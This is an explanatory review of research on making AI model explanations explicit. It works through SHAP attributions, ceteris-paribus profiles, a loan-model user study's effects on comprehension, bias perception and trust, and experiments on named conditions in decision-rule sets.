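# Making implicit AI explanations explicit: what has been tried and what it does to comprehension, fairness judgements and trust

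## Implicit and explicit content in explanations, and how understanding is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that develops ways to show people how a model reaches its outputs and tests whether people understand these explanations. A model is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction, such as a score, a probability, or a yes or no. Many of the models that banks and hospitals use are too complex for even a specialist to follow, so an explanation usually comes from a second procedure, which probes the model and turns the results into a chart, a rule or a few sentences. Readers often have to work out from the chart what they most want to know, such as which feature mattered most. Experimenters have tried stating this information in words, and have measured the effect on people's understanding, their sense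 of whether the model is fair, and their trust in it.

### One refusal, two explanations

In an invented example, a bank's model scores loan applicants, and the bank lends to those who score 50 or above. The score starts at 40. It gains half a point for each thousand pounds of yearly income, loses one point for each per cent of income that goes on existing debts, and gains two points for each year in the current job. One applicant earns £44,000, spends 35% of it on debts and has held the job for eight years, which makes 40 + 22 − 35 + 16 = 43, so the bank refuses the loan. An average applicant, with £50,000, 20% and five years, would have scored 55.

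One way to explain the refusal is a bar chart with a signed number on each bar: debts −15, years in the job +6, income −3. Each number is a feature attribution, which measures how far one input feature pushed this prediction up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out the general form of such explanations, in which the prediction equals a base value plus the sum of the feature attributions.

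$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The base value $\phi_0$ is the model's average prediction when none of the applicant's features are known, here 55. Adding the contributions to it gives the applicant's prediction, 55 − 15 + 6 − 3 = 43. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, calculates each contribution by adding the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averaging those changes over every possible order. When the model is a weighted sum of features and the features are independent, each contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. For debts, that is −1 × (35 − 20) = −15.

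The bank could instead send three line graphs, one for each feature. Each curve shows how this applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed, and a dot marks the applicant's actual position. Biecek and Burzykowski describe the technique in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of their textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*. The Latin means "other things held constant", and some studies call the same graph an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The profile for feature $j$ is the function $h(z) = f(x^{j|=z})$, the model's output for this case with feature $j$ set to $z$. For the refused applicant, the income curve rises from 31 at £20,000 to 91 at £140,000, and the debt curve falls from 78 at no debt to 28 when debts take up half of income.

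These graphs don't show a number for each feature's importance, so readers have to compare the curves to judge it. A companion chapter, *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, measures importance as the average vertical distance between the curve and the current prediction. A feature that doesn't affect the prediction has a flat curve and a distance of zero. The table lists these distances beside the attributions, with all values in each plotted range weighted equally.

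| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Feature attribution | Score along the profile | Average distance from 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, % of income | 35 | 20 | −15 | 78 to 28 | 14.5 |
| Years in job | 8 | 5 | +6 | 27 to 67 | 10.4 |
| Income, £ thousand | 44 | 50 | −3 | 31 to 91 | 20.4 |

Income is the least important feature by attribution and the most important by distance, and both calculations are correct. The attribution is small because this applicant's income is close to the average, while the distance is large because income varies widely and the score would change with it. The oscillations chapter notes that its measure does not add up to the prediction, as Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, do. So a person who correctly infers importance from a profile can still reach a different answer from the one on the bar chart.

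The bar chart also leaves out the direction in which each feature would have to change. Debts and income both have negative bars, but the applicant would have to lower debts and raise income to get the loan. The profiles make this difference easy to see.

Both explanations are local, meaning they concern a single prediction. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour across all its predictions, for instance by ranking features by their overall influence. Both local explanations also describe only the model, not what would happen in reality. In Biecek and Burzykowski's example, a profile for a cancer-survival model shows how the model's output would change with a different treatment, but causal research is needed to learn how the patient's actual prospects would change. When features are correlated, as floor area and number of rooms are in house-price data, changing one while holding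 the other fixed produces cases that do not exist.

Even when an attribution is printed, the reader still has to supply what it is being compared with. If the bank had used a typical successful applicant on £60,000 as its reference, the income bar would have read −8 instead of −3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so attributions are less settled than they look on a chart.

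### Restating, adding, and stating a limit

Explicit content is information that an explanation states directly, as a printed value, a label, a name or a sentence. Implicit content is information that a reader must infer from the explanation. Explanation tools in use contain both kinds. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) examined 26 visualisations from 20 explanation tools and recorded for each whether a reader had to infer the direction of a feature's effect, its size, or the prediction itself.

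The theory behind the distinction between implicit and explicit content is older than explainable AI. Simon (1978), in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, described two ways in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if a person can also draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of work. Simon's example is a rectangle cut in half by a vertical line and also cut by a diagonal. A person can work out whether the two lines cross from a set of axioms, a set of coordinates or a pencil drawing, but using the axioms takes a proof and using the coordinates takes a pair of equations, while with the drawing the person only has to look. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, applied this to diagrams and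 sentences, and noted that how easily people recognise something may depend strongly on whether it is explicit. For example, a sentence can say that a line crosses two parallel lines without mentioning the eight angles this creates, while a drawing of the lines shows the angles.

An experimenter who adds text to an explanation may be restating its content, adding new content or stating a limit. Suppose the bank writes under the debt curve, "Your score would reach 50 if your debts fell to 28% of your income." A patient reader could have read that off the curve, so the sentence restates content and saves the reader the work. If the bank instead prints "−15" beside the curve, it adds content, because the figure depends on what the average applicant spends on debts, which the profile doesn't show. The bank could also state a limit by writing, "This curve does not show how much your debts contributed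 to your score of 43." This tells the reader nothing more about the model, but it may make them less inclined to look for something the curve lacks. All nine people whom Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed for *Explanation Navigator* read such curves this way, trying to rank features by the curves' shape.

An experimenter who doesn't separate restating implicit content from adding new content will misread the results. If people do better once the bank has printed "−15", but the other group never had that fact, the result shows only that more information helps. To attribute the gain to explicitness, the experimenter would need a comparison group that could work out the same fact from its own explanation. The distinction also matters for design. If restating is enough, a developer can improve a chart by labelling it, with no new calculation, but if the benefit comes from added content,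 the developer first has to decide what else to explain, which depends on what readers are trying to find out.

Few experiments separate restating what an explanation already contains from adding new information. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) put text written by a language model next to explanation charts, and the text drew on both the chart and background material about the scenario. Kaufman and colleagues printed feature impacts on ceteris-paribus profiles, which restated the profile if the figures came from the curve but added information if they came from an attribution method. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi partly separated the two. One group saw only an explanation, a second could also question a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not support, and a third had a chatbot that did this and then gave a further explanation to fill the gap.

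Whether a sentence restates an explanation or adds to it also depends on the reader. In Larkin and Simon's chess example, an expert sees at once that a file is open, while a beginner sees only some empty squares. Similarly, someone who has never learnt that a wide swing in a profile signals a sensitive feature cannot derive importance from it, so a sentence about the swing adds information for them. This matters because most participants in these studies are lay people. Of the 818 in Kaufman and colleagues' surveys, 608 described themselves as beginners in machine learning or as having no knowledge of it. A short tutorial taught participants how to estimate importance from a profile, so the experiment partly tested how well the tutorial had worked.

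### Measuring what people understood

The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask factual questions with right answers. After each of seven loan decisions, Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model would approve the person, which feature had the most predictive power for the decision, and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. They added up the correct answers. From here on, comprehension means the share or number of factual questions about a model or explanation that a person answers correctly.

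*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, points out that multiple-choice scores can overstate understanding, because people may recognise an answer they could not have produced, or simply guess. A more awkward problem for research on explicitness is that a question may suit one explanation better than another. If a chart prints the number that a question asks for, the question tests only whether people can read the chart. Kaufman and colleagues concede that ceteris-paribus profiles were not designed to show feature importance, so asking about it favours the bar chart. A careful reader of the invented applicant's profiles might well answer "income" and be marked wrong.

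Simulation tasks partly avoid this problem. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where a person predicts the model's output from the features and the explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where the person changes a feature to get a different output. For example, a person might be asked whether the bank would lend to someone with the same income and debts but twelve years in the job. It would, with an output of 51. Answering requires some understanding of how the model works, and no label on the original chart states the answer.

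Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation with 200 people and a made-up classifier, so that prior knowledge of the subject could not help. Participants saw a time series with the supposedly decisive stretch highlighted and predicted whether the AI would label it A or B. They did twenty rounds with feedback, then twenty without, and only the second twenty counted. Even among those whose highlighting was entirely correct, only some predicted well above chance. Some of the good predictors described the wrong pattern when asked afterwards what the AI had used. A free-text question about the rule can therefore catch errors that a prediction score misses, so prediction and description need separate tests.

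Asking people how well they understood is much easier than testing them, but it measures perceived understanding, which is a poor substitute for comprehension. In Kaufman and colleagues' surveys the correlation between the two was 0.33, so self-ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in actual scores. Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. This is a problem because people outside a laboratory have no means of knowing whether an explanation is correct. Truss and colleagues measured only perceived understanding, and say that they did not test people's mental models objectively.

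None of these measures detects people who read too much into an explanation. To detect them, researchers ask questions that the explanation cannot settle and offer "cannot tell" as an answer. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people explanations of disease-risk predictions, each with one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open. Participants judged each statement true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100 so that the researchers could tell hesitant errors from confident ones. Correctly answering that the explanation cannot settle a question is called out-of-scope recognition. It needs to be reported separately because an overall score can hide a lack of understanding. In the later *Explanation Navigator* experiment, "cannot tell" was the right answer to six of the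 ten questions, so a participant who always chose it would have scored 60% without understanding anything.

Response time is the measure closest to Simon's idea, because a restatement is supposed to save work. If people answer faster with a label and just as accurately, the label has saved them work, but accuracy scores alone would not show it. Response times are hard to interpret when the explicit version is also longer, as when an experimenter adds a paragraph. Readers might take longer because they are confused or interested, or only because there is more to read.

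### Measuring judgements of fairness and trust

Bias perception is the extent to which a person judges a model to be unfair or discriminatory, whether or not it is. Kaufman and colleagues measured it with four yes-or-no items: whether the model includes potentially discriminating factors, whether it uses all the features it should, whether it avoids unnecessary ones, and whether it is fair. The second and third items can capture objections unrelated to discrimination. Someone who thinks a lender's model should also use credit history would raise the bias score without having noticed anything about sex or age. Some participants also judged the model discriminatory because sex and age were listed as features, even when the researchers had constrained it to treat the groups alike. A rise in bias perception is therefore desirable only if the model is biased, and an experiment needs both a fair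 and an unfair model to show that people are telling them apart.

Studies usually measure trust by asking participants to rate their confidence in a model's accuracy and their willingness to rely on it. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how far they would trust the model to decide on a loan for themselves and for other people, how far they trusted its training data, and how accurate they thought the model was. They also asked whether computer models can be trusted with human decisions at all, a general attitude that one chart is unlikely to shift much.

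Trust ratings are separate from reliance, which researchers measure by recording whether people follow a model's advice. The two can differ because people sometimes accept a recommendation from a system they distrust. Reliance can be judged against a standard called appropriate reliance, which means taking the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust ratings have no such built-in standard. If an explanation reveals that a lending model penalises women, a fall in trust is the desired result. Researchers can use mediation analysis to examine whether understanding affects trust directly or through perceived unfairness. This statistical method splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

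### Comparing groups and sizing the difference

In a between-subjects experiment, each person sees one version of the explanation, and the researcher compares groups. Kaufman and colleagues used this design, with 75 people recruited for each version. In a within-subjects experiment, the same person sees every version. Truss and colleagues' 128 participants rated charts both with and without text, so differences in ability or mood between people largely cancelled out. This design gives precise results with fewer participants, but people who have seen the explicit version know what to look for in the implicit one, and may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Some studies combine the two designs. In the disease-risk experiment, each person saw all four types of explanation but only one of the two kinds of model.

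To compare results from tests with different scales, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores around their mean. The result is Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group scores higher than about 58% of the other group when d is 0.2, and about 69% when d is 0.5, so the groups overlap heavily even with a medium effect. To convert a difference in rating points to d, it is divided by the standard deviation. A gain of 0.3 points on a five-point scale is therefore a d of 0.3 only if the standard deviation is one point, and the same gain gives a larger d if people's ratings cluster more tightly.

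## Printing feature effects on a chart that leaves them to be inferred

Printing each feature's effect on the chart makes an explanation more explicit, because readers no longer have to work the effect out. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested this with ceteris-paribus profiles. Printing the effects clearly raised comprehension scores. People also saw slightly more bias in the model and trusted it slightly less, but the evidence for those two changes is weak. The researchers had first catalogued existing explanation charts, and got the idea that explicitness might matter from comparing six of them.

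### A catalogue of explanation charts

Kaufman and colleagues collected charts from four surveys of explanation tools and an online list of resources. They kept tools that anyone can download and that explain single predictions from tabular data (data in rows and columns), but left out those that explain only in text. The first author went through the remaining 26 charts in growing batches, consulting the co-authors and noting every design choice that affects how a chart conveys a feature's impact on one prediction.

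The resulting taxonomy describes each chart by 27 yes-or-no properties. Most record whether the chart uses a particular visual means, such as colour, bars, printed numbers or position, to show the direction or size of a feature's effect, or the prediction. Others record whether the chart gives a base value, sorts feature values into ranges, or shows alternative cases with their predictions. Three cover explicitness, one each for direction, size and prediction.

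In the taxonomy, "explicit" covers slightly more than printed values and sentences. The SHAP force plot, which draws each feature's contribution as a segment of one long bar, counts as explicit because readers can see the contribution itself. A ceteris-paribus profile counts as implicit because readers see only a curve and have to derive the contribution from it.

### The loan task

Participants took an online survey about a model that recommended whether to give people loans. The researchers trained the model on the Census Income dataset, which contains 14 demographic features and the incomes of 48,842 people. The dataset has no loan data, so they turned income predictions into loan recommendations. They used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees into a model too complex to read directly, and gave it five features: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex.

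The model was biased against women. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for a loan. On a test set, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women, so the women's rate fell from about a third of the men's to about a seventeenth. The model also favoured older people, recommending loans for 27% of those above the median age of 37 and 5.4% of those below it. Participants who called the model unfair were right by the standard of demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups.

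A short tutorial first taught participants to read their chart, using a model that predicts from the weather whether someone should wear a coat. The survey then presented seven scenarios, all with real people from the dataset. Three showed a man, three showed a woman, and the seventh compared a man and a woman who matched on every feature except sex. The model recommended a loan for only one of those two, so the survey included strong evidence that sex affected the decisions, whichever chart participants saw.

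The researchers refined their questions in two pilot studies with over 200 people each. For the main surveys, they recruited 825 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, aiming for equal numbers of men and women. After attention checks, 818 remained. The survey had eleven versions, six for comparing existing charts and five for the controlled experiments.

### Six existing charts

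Four of the six charts show feature contributions directly. The SHAP waterfall plot stacks them as labelled bars that lead from the base value to the prediction. In the coat example, the base value is 0.638, the contributions are +0.26, −0.12 and +0.08, and the prediction is 0.861, allowing for rounding. The SHAP force plot puts the same contributions into a single bar. LIME makes small changes to a case, records how the model's output changes, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and shows that sum as coloured bars with a table. ELI5 traces the case through the model's decision trees and lists each feature's contribution in a coloured table.

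The other two charts leave the reader to infer the features' contributions. Ceteris-paribus profiles use a line for a numerical feature and bars for a categorical one. Anchors gives a rule, a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, along with examples that do or don't meet those conditions.

These tools normally calculate importance in different ways. To compare only the designs, the researchers gave every chart the same feature order and contribution values, using SHAP's order as the default. The table shows average scores. Higher scores mean better comprehension, more perceived bias and more trust.

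| Chart | How readers learn a feature's effect | Comprehension | Bias perception | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Coloured bars and a table | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked bars with numbers | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | Segments of one bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | Coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | By inference from the graphs | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
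| Anchors | By inference from a rule | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Comprehension scores averaged 38.97 for the four explicit charts and 23.46 for the two implicit ones. People who saw the implicit charts also perceived less bias and, on average, trusted the model more.

Most of the comprehension score comes from questions about which features pushed the decision each way. These account for 27.8 of LIME's total of 41.2 points, with another 7.73 for saying whether the model would approve the loan and 5.70 for naming the most important feature. The score for loan decisions can exceed seven presumably because the last scenario had two applicants, making eight decisions. The questions about direction seem to have earned a point for each feature, so with eight applicants and five features the maximum total would be 56. Random guessing would then average about 26, so people with the two implicit charts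 may have done no better than guessing.

The comparison can't show that explicitness caused the difference, because the charts differ in many other ways. Both implicit charts also show alternative cases and their predictions, which gives readers more to take in. Profiles spread the explanation over five graphs and are the only chart of the six with neither colour nor text to mark the direction of an effect. Anchors gives a rule and doesn't show the size of any feature's effect. With only two implicit charts, anything unusual about either one strongly affects the average.

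Participants' comments suggest that colour matters a great deal. When asked which elements had helped most and least with understanding the model, 186 people named colour among the most helpful and only 31 among the least. For printed values, the counts were 99 and 69. The advantage of the explicit charts may therefore have come partly from colour, and printing numbers on a plain curve might help less than the 15-point gap suggests.

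Among charts that show contributions, the exact design seems to matter less. Collaris, Liang and Willemsen compared three such charts in two experiments with 546 people in total. Bar charts and waterfall plots worked equally well, even though the questions focused on properties that waterfall plots emphasise. Force plots seemed to do somewhat worse. Comprehension scores for the four explicit charts in the loan surveys were also within five points of each other.

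### Judging importance from a curve

Judging a feature's importance by how much its profile swings, as the tutorial taught the ceteris-paribus group to do, is harder than it sounds. Written as a formula, the average distance that *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* uses to measure importance is:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\left|h(z_l) - f(x)\right|$$

Here $h$ is the profile, $f(x)$ is the current prediction, and $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the $k$ feature values tried.

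Suppose the model gives an applicant a 0.4 probability of approval. When age is set to five evenly spaced values, the prediction is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The distances from the current prediction are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the average is 0.12. A second feature, whether the applicant works full time, has only two values, and the prediction is 0.4 with the applicant's actual value and 0.6 with the other. The distances are 0 and 0.2, so the average is 0.10. Age is therefore slightly more important.

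Few people would see this by looking at the graphs. Age is a sloping line that covers a range of 0.4, and working full time is two bars that differ by 0.2. Readers who compare the total ranges will think age is twice as important, while those who look for the largest possible improvement will call it a tie, because either feature could raise the prediction by 0.2. A reader has to estimate the average distance along the line and compare it with the average of the two bars, then do the same for the other features, to get the right answer.

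The answer also depends on how common each value is, which the curve doesn't show. The calculation above gives all five ages equal weight. If 40% of applicants are the same age as this one, 20% are at each neighbouring age and 10% are at each extreme, the average for age falls to 0.08. If the two values of the other feature are equally common, its average stays at 0.10, and it becomes the more important feature.

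Near-ties also occur with real data. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* analyses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a 47-year-old man in first class, the number of siblings and spouses on board has an importance of 0.1686 and age 0.1674. Most passengers had no siblings or spouses with them, so this feature becomes much less important when common values get more weight.

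Feature attribution can give yet another ranking. If the model simply adds up the effects of its features and all five ages are equally common, the attribution for age is the current prediction minus the average of the curve, 0.4 − 0.4, or zero. For the two-valued feature it is 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.10. A participant who followed the tutorial perfectly would choose age, but an answer key based on attributions would mark the other feature as correct. The measures conflicted in the same way for the invented loan applicant's income and debts. The conflict matters here because the researchers used SHAP's order of importance for every chart.

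The direction of a feature's effect is also hard to read from a profile. The age curve in the example falls to 0.2 on one side of the applicant's age and rises to 0.6 on the other. Whether the applicant's age is "pushing" the model towards yes or no depends on which other ages it is compared with, and the reader has to choose those ages. Participants had to answer this question for every feature of every applicant.

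### Adding values on mouse-over

In the explicitness experiment, one group saw ordinary ceteris-paribus profiles and the other saw the same profiles with extra information that appeared when they moved the mouse over a graph. In Kaufman and colleagues' example, the applicant is 55, and the added text gives the model's prediction as 0.413 and the contribution of age as +0.07, meaning that age pushed the prediction up. Everything else, including the model and the scenarios, was the same for both groups.

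The researchers expected the extra information to increase comprehension and bias perception and to reduce trust, and all three changed as expected. Comprehension rose by d = 0.68. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the printed values did better than about 75% of those without them. Bias perception rose by d = 0.22 and trust fell by d = 0.26, so the groups overlapped almost completely on both. The reported p-value was below 0.001 for all three, which means that if the change to the chart had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed would be less than 0.1% for each measure.

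The paper gives no average scores for the group with printed values, so readers can't see directly how far the values closed the gap with charts like LIME, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In the six-chart survey, a regression of bias perception on comprehension had a slope of 0.27, and comprehension accounted for 3,577 units of squared variation in bias perception. Dividing 3,577 by the slope squared gives the total squared variation in comprehension, about 49,000, or 112 for each of the 438 participants. About half of this comes from differences between the charts' average scores. The rest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 points among people who saw the same chart.

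An effect of 0.68 would then equal about five points, if the researchers calculated it from each person's total score. That is a third of the 15-point gap between ordinary profiles and the average explicit chart. People with the improved profiles would still have scored about ten points lower than people with an ordinary bar chart or table of contributions. One reason may be that the values were hidden until participants moved the mouse. Anyone who didn't move it saw the implicit version, and the paper doesn't report how many people that was.

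### What could explain the gain in comprehension

The added text stated the prediction and the direction and size of each feature's effect, so the experiment can't show which of the three helped. Direction is the most likely, because most of the score comes from questions about direction, which people can answer by reading a plus or minus sign. Printing the size of each effect could add at most about one point per applicant, by helping people name the most important feature. If direction is what helped, coloured or signed labels could provide most of the benefit without any printed decimals.

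The text also matched the test unusually closely. The printed prediction, size and sign each answered one of the three comprehension questions, so someone could score well by reading the labels and ignoring the curves. A better test of understanding would have asked what the model would recommend if the applicant worked ten more hours a week, which can be read from a profile but not from a contribution value. The researchers concede that profiles were not designed to show importance, and write that they could not ask questions better suited to profiles because the other charts lacked the necessary information.

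The labels also probably added new information to the chart. The importance measure derived from a profile is an average distance, so it is never negative, but the printed values have signs. They are also called "contribution values", which fits the SHAP values that the researchers used to standardise the charts. If they are SHAP values, the group with labels probably had information that the other group could not have worked out from its graphs.

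A purer test would only restate what the curve already shows. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program for exploring models that does this with similar curves for single cases. Users can hover over any point to see its exact value, and a grey line marks the threshold above which the model gives a positive classification. These features would help people tell whether the model approves the loan and save them from estimating heights by eye, but they would still have to work out which feature mattered most. An experiment could separate the benefit of easier reading from the benefit of extra information by comparing three groups, shown plain curves, curves with their own values printed, and curves with contribution values.

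Another weakness is that the researchers compared new participants' answers with those already collected for the ordinary profiles in the earlier six-chart survey. Because they did not randomly assign people to the two groups, the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the chart, such as when they took part or what kinds of people signed up.

Reusing the old group also creates a risk of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme on a second measurement. Of the six charts, ordinary profiles had the lowest perceived bias and the highest trust. Part of that was probably luck, and a second group shown the same unlabelled profiles would probably have perceived more bias and trusted the model less. The experiment found these same two changes, so some of the apparent effect of the labels could have occurred without them. This is a smaller concern for comprehension,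 where the change was much larger and there were good reasons to expect it.

### Seeing bias in the printed values

The small rise in bias perception is surprising at first, because the ordinary profiles already showed directly how the model treated sex. Sex is a categorical feature, so its profile is a bar chart, with one bar for men and one for women, that shows what the model would predict for the same applicant if only their sex were different. This is close to a direct test for discrimination, yet people who saw these charts perceived less bias than people with any of the other five.

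This may be because participants had to notice the sex graph among four others and realise what the difference between its bars meant. A negative contribution printed beside a woman's sex is harder to miss. But the label gives only the effect of sex on one prediction, so readers still have to decide whether that effect is discriminatory and whether it holds for women in general.

Stating outright that a model is biased may influence people more than printing its feature effects. In an earlier project with more than 1,500 participants, *My Model Is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Kaufman and several of the same colleagues found that telling people a model was biased had a bigger impact than showing them its past biased performance. Participants also gave fairness more weight when they read about it in text than when they saw it in a bar chart. These experiments tested which models people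 choose to trust, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the loan surveys, but they suggest that printing a feature's effect leaves much of the inference about bias to the reader.

The labels also had limited room to change people's minds. Both groups saw the matched man and woman who got different recommendations and saw sex listed among the features, which Kaufman and colleagues note may have led them to expect bias. Labels might make more difference with a less familiar kind of bias or without the matched pair.

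### The problem with the small p-values

The effects on bias perception and trust are too small to produce p-values below 0.001 if each participant counted once. For two groups of $n$ people each, a standard test statistic, $t$, follows from the effect size:

$$t = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

With 75 people in each group, an effect of 0.22 gives t = 1.35 and a p-value of about 0.18. The effect of 0.26 on trust gives a p-value of about 0.11. Neither is below the researchers' significance threshold of 0.05. With groups of this size, a p-value below 0.001 requires an effect of about 0.55 or larger, and only the effect on comprehension is that large.

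The researchers used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test instead because the scores did not follow a bell curve. It compares the ranks of people's scores rather than their averages, so its p-values need not match the formula exactly, but the mismatch here is large. To reach p = 0.001 with 75 people per group, a random person from one group would have to outscore a random person from the other about 66% of the time. An effect of 0.22 normally corresponds to 56%. A few extreme scores could produce that combination, but this is unlikely to have happened for both bias perception and trust.

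A more likely explanation is that each person was counted several times. Participants answered the same questions in all seven scenarios, so 75 people produced 525 sets of answers. If the researchers treated these as 525 separate observations, effects of 0.22 and 0.26 would give p-values below 0.001. The paper refers readers to its supplementary materials for the full analysis and doesn't state whether the test counted people or sets of answers, though it reports trust scenario by scenario in one other analysis. The same mismatch appears in the experiment on reducing perceived bias, where a difference in comprehension of d = −0.07 has a p-value below 0.01. An ordinary test would need about 2,700 observations per group to produce that result, so even counting scenarios separately doesn't explain it.

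Counting scenarios as separate observations overstates the evidence, because answers from one person tend to be alike. Someone who thinks the model is unfair in the first scenario will probably think so in the second. The effective number of observations depends on $\rho$, the correlation between one person's answers in different scenarios:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n \times m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

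Here $m$ is the number of scenarios. The effective sample size falls from 525, the number of observations, when the correlation is 0 to 75, the number of people, when it is 1. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 131. The table shows how the p-values change.

| Outcome | Effect size | Each person counts once | 525 independent observations | Correlation of 0.5 within each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
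| Comprehension | 0.68 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Bias perception | 0.22 | 0.18 | below 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Trust | −0.26 | 0.11 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |

The gain in comprehension therefore holds under all of these assumptions. The change in bias perception would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the correlation were below about 0.38, and the change in trust only if it were below about 0.59. The true correlations may well be higher. Several questions, such as whether the model is fair or includes discriminating factors, are about the model as a whole, so people have little reason to change their answers from one applicant to the next. Trust probably varies more, since participants trusted the model more in scenarios where they thought it would give them a loan.

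Researchers can avoid the problem with a mixed model, which estimates each person's tendency to give high or low ratings and accounts for it when testing the difference between conditions. For the loan surveys, this would show how much of the change in trust remains, but it could not make up for the small number of people. To have a 90% chance of detecting effects this small with one score per person, an experiment would need about 310 people in each group for trust and about 430 for bias perception.

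## Giving names to conditions that recur inside a rule

Printing values on the loan charts raised comprehension, but it probably also gave readers information that the plain charts lacked. Naming a condition that recurs in a set of rules is a purer test of explicitness, because the name adds no information about the model and only saves readers from having to notice the repetition. In two experiments by overlapping research teams, people took longer to answer questions when the conditions had names and were not significantly more accurate.

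### The same rules written twice

A decision set is a list of if-then rules. Each rule combines conditions with "and" and "or" and ends in an outcome, so a reader looks for the rule that fits the case and reads off the outcome. A decision set can be the model itself or a simplified description of how a more complex model behaves near one case.

Suppose the invented bank uses four rules, two of which contain the same compound condition. The bank can write the condition out in both rules, or name and define it once at the top and then use the name.

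| | Condition repeated in full | Condition named |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | "Irregular income" means self-employed or on a short contract |
| Rule 1 | (Self-employed or on a short contract) and has savings → small loan | Irregular income and has savings → small loan |
| Rule 2 | (Self-employed or on a short contract) and has no savings → refusal | Irregular income and has no savings → refusal |
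| Rule 3 | Permanent job and has savings → large loan | Permanent job and has savings → large loan |
| Rule 4 | Permanent job and has no savings → small loan | Permanent job and has no savings → small loan |

When the condition is written out, a reader makes four checks for an applicant with a short contract and no savings: the contract and savings in rule 1, where only the contract matches, and the same two in rule 2, where both match. When the condition is named, the reader must first find the short contract in the definition and remember that this applicant has an irregular income. The same four checks follow, making five in total.

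A name can still make the text shorter. If a condition has $k$ parts and appears in $r$ rules, writing it out each time takes $kr$ terms. Naming it takes $k + 1$ terms for the definition and $r$ for the references. The named version is therefore shorter only when

$$(k-1)(r-1) > 2$$

The bank's condition has two parts and appears in two rules, so naming it increases the number of terms from four to five. If the condition had three parts and appeared in three rules, naming it would reduce the number of terms from nine to seven.

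### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared named and unnamed conditions in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with more kinds of question in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Both teams wrote the rules by hand to imitate the output of a machine-learning system. The rules described which foods an alien liked in various settings, or which drugs suited its symptoms. Participants could not rely on what they knew about food or medicine, and each question involved a different alien. An on-screen dictionary supplied the other facts they needed, such as that bagels, rice and pasta are grains.

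Lage and colleagues gave participants three observations about each alien and asked them to choose a recommendation that fitted the rules (simulation), judge whether a given recommendation fitted (verification), or judge whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with it (counterfactual). The decision sets had four rules and one, three or five compound conditions, either named or written out. Each participant answered questions covering all 18 combinations of question type, number of compound conditions and format. Narayanan and colleagues had asked only verification questions, ten per person, with one to five compound conditions.

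Both teams expected names to save time. They cite the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, but that a meaningful group can count as one item. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

The opposite happened in all four comparisons. The table gives the results as the papers' own tables report them.

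| Experiment | Domain | Participants analysed | Time saved by leaving conditions unnamed | Time added by each further compound condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | Recipes | 77 | 15.3 s | 8.4 s |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Medicines | 73 | 11.8 s | 4.6 s |
| Lage and colleagues | Recipes | 62 | 7.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Lage and colleagues | Medicines | 55 | 13.0 s | 6.0 s |

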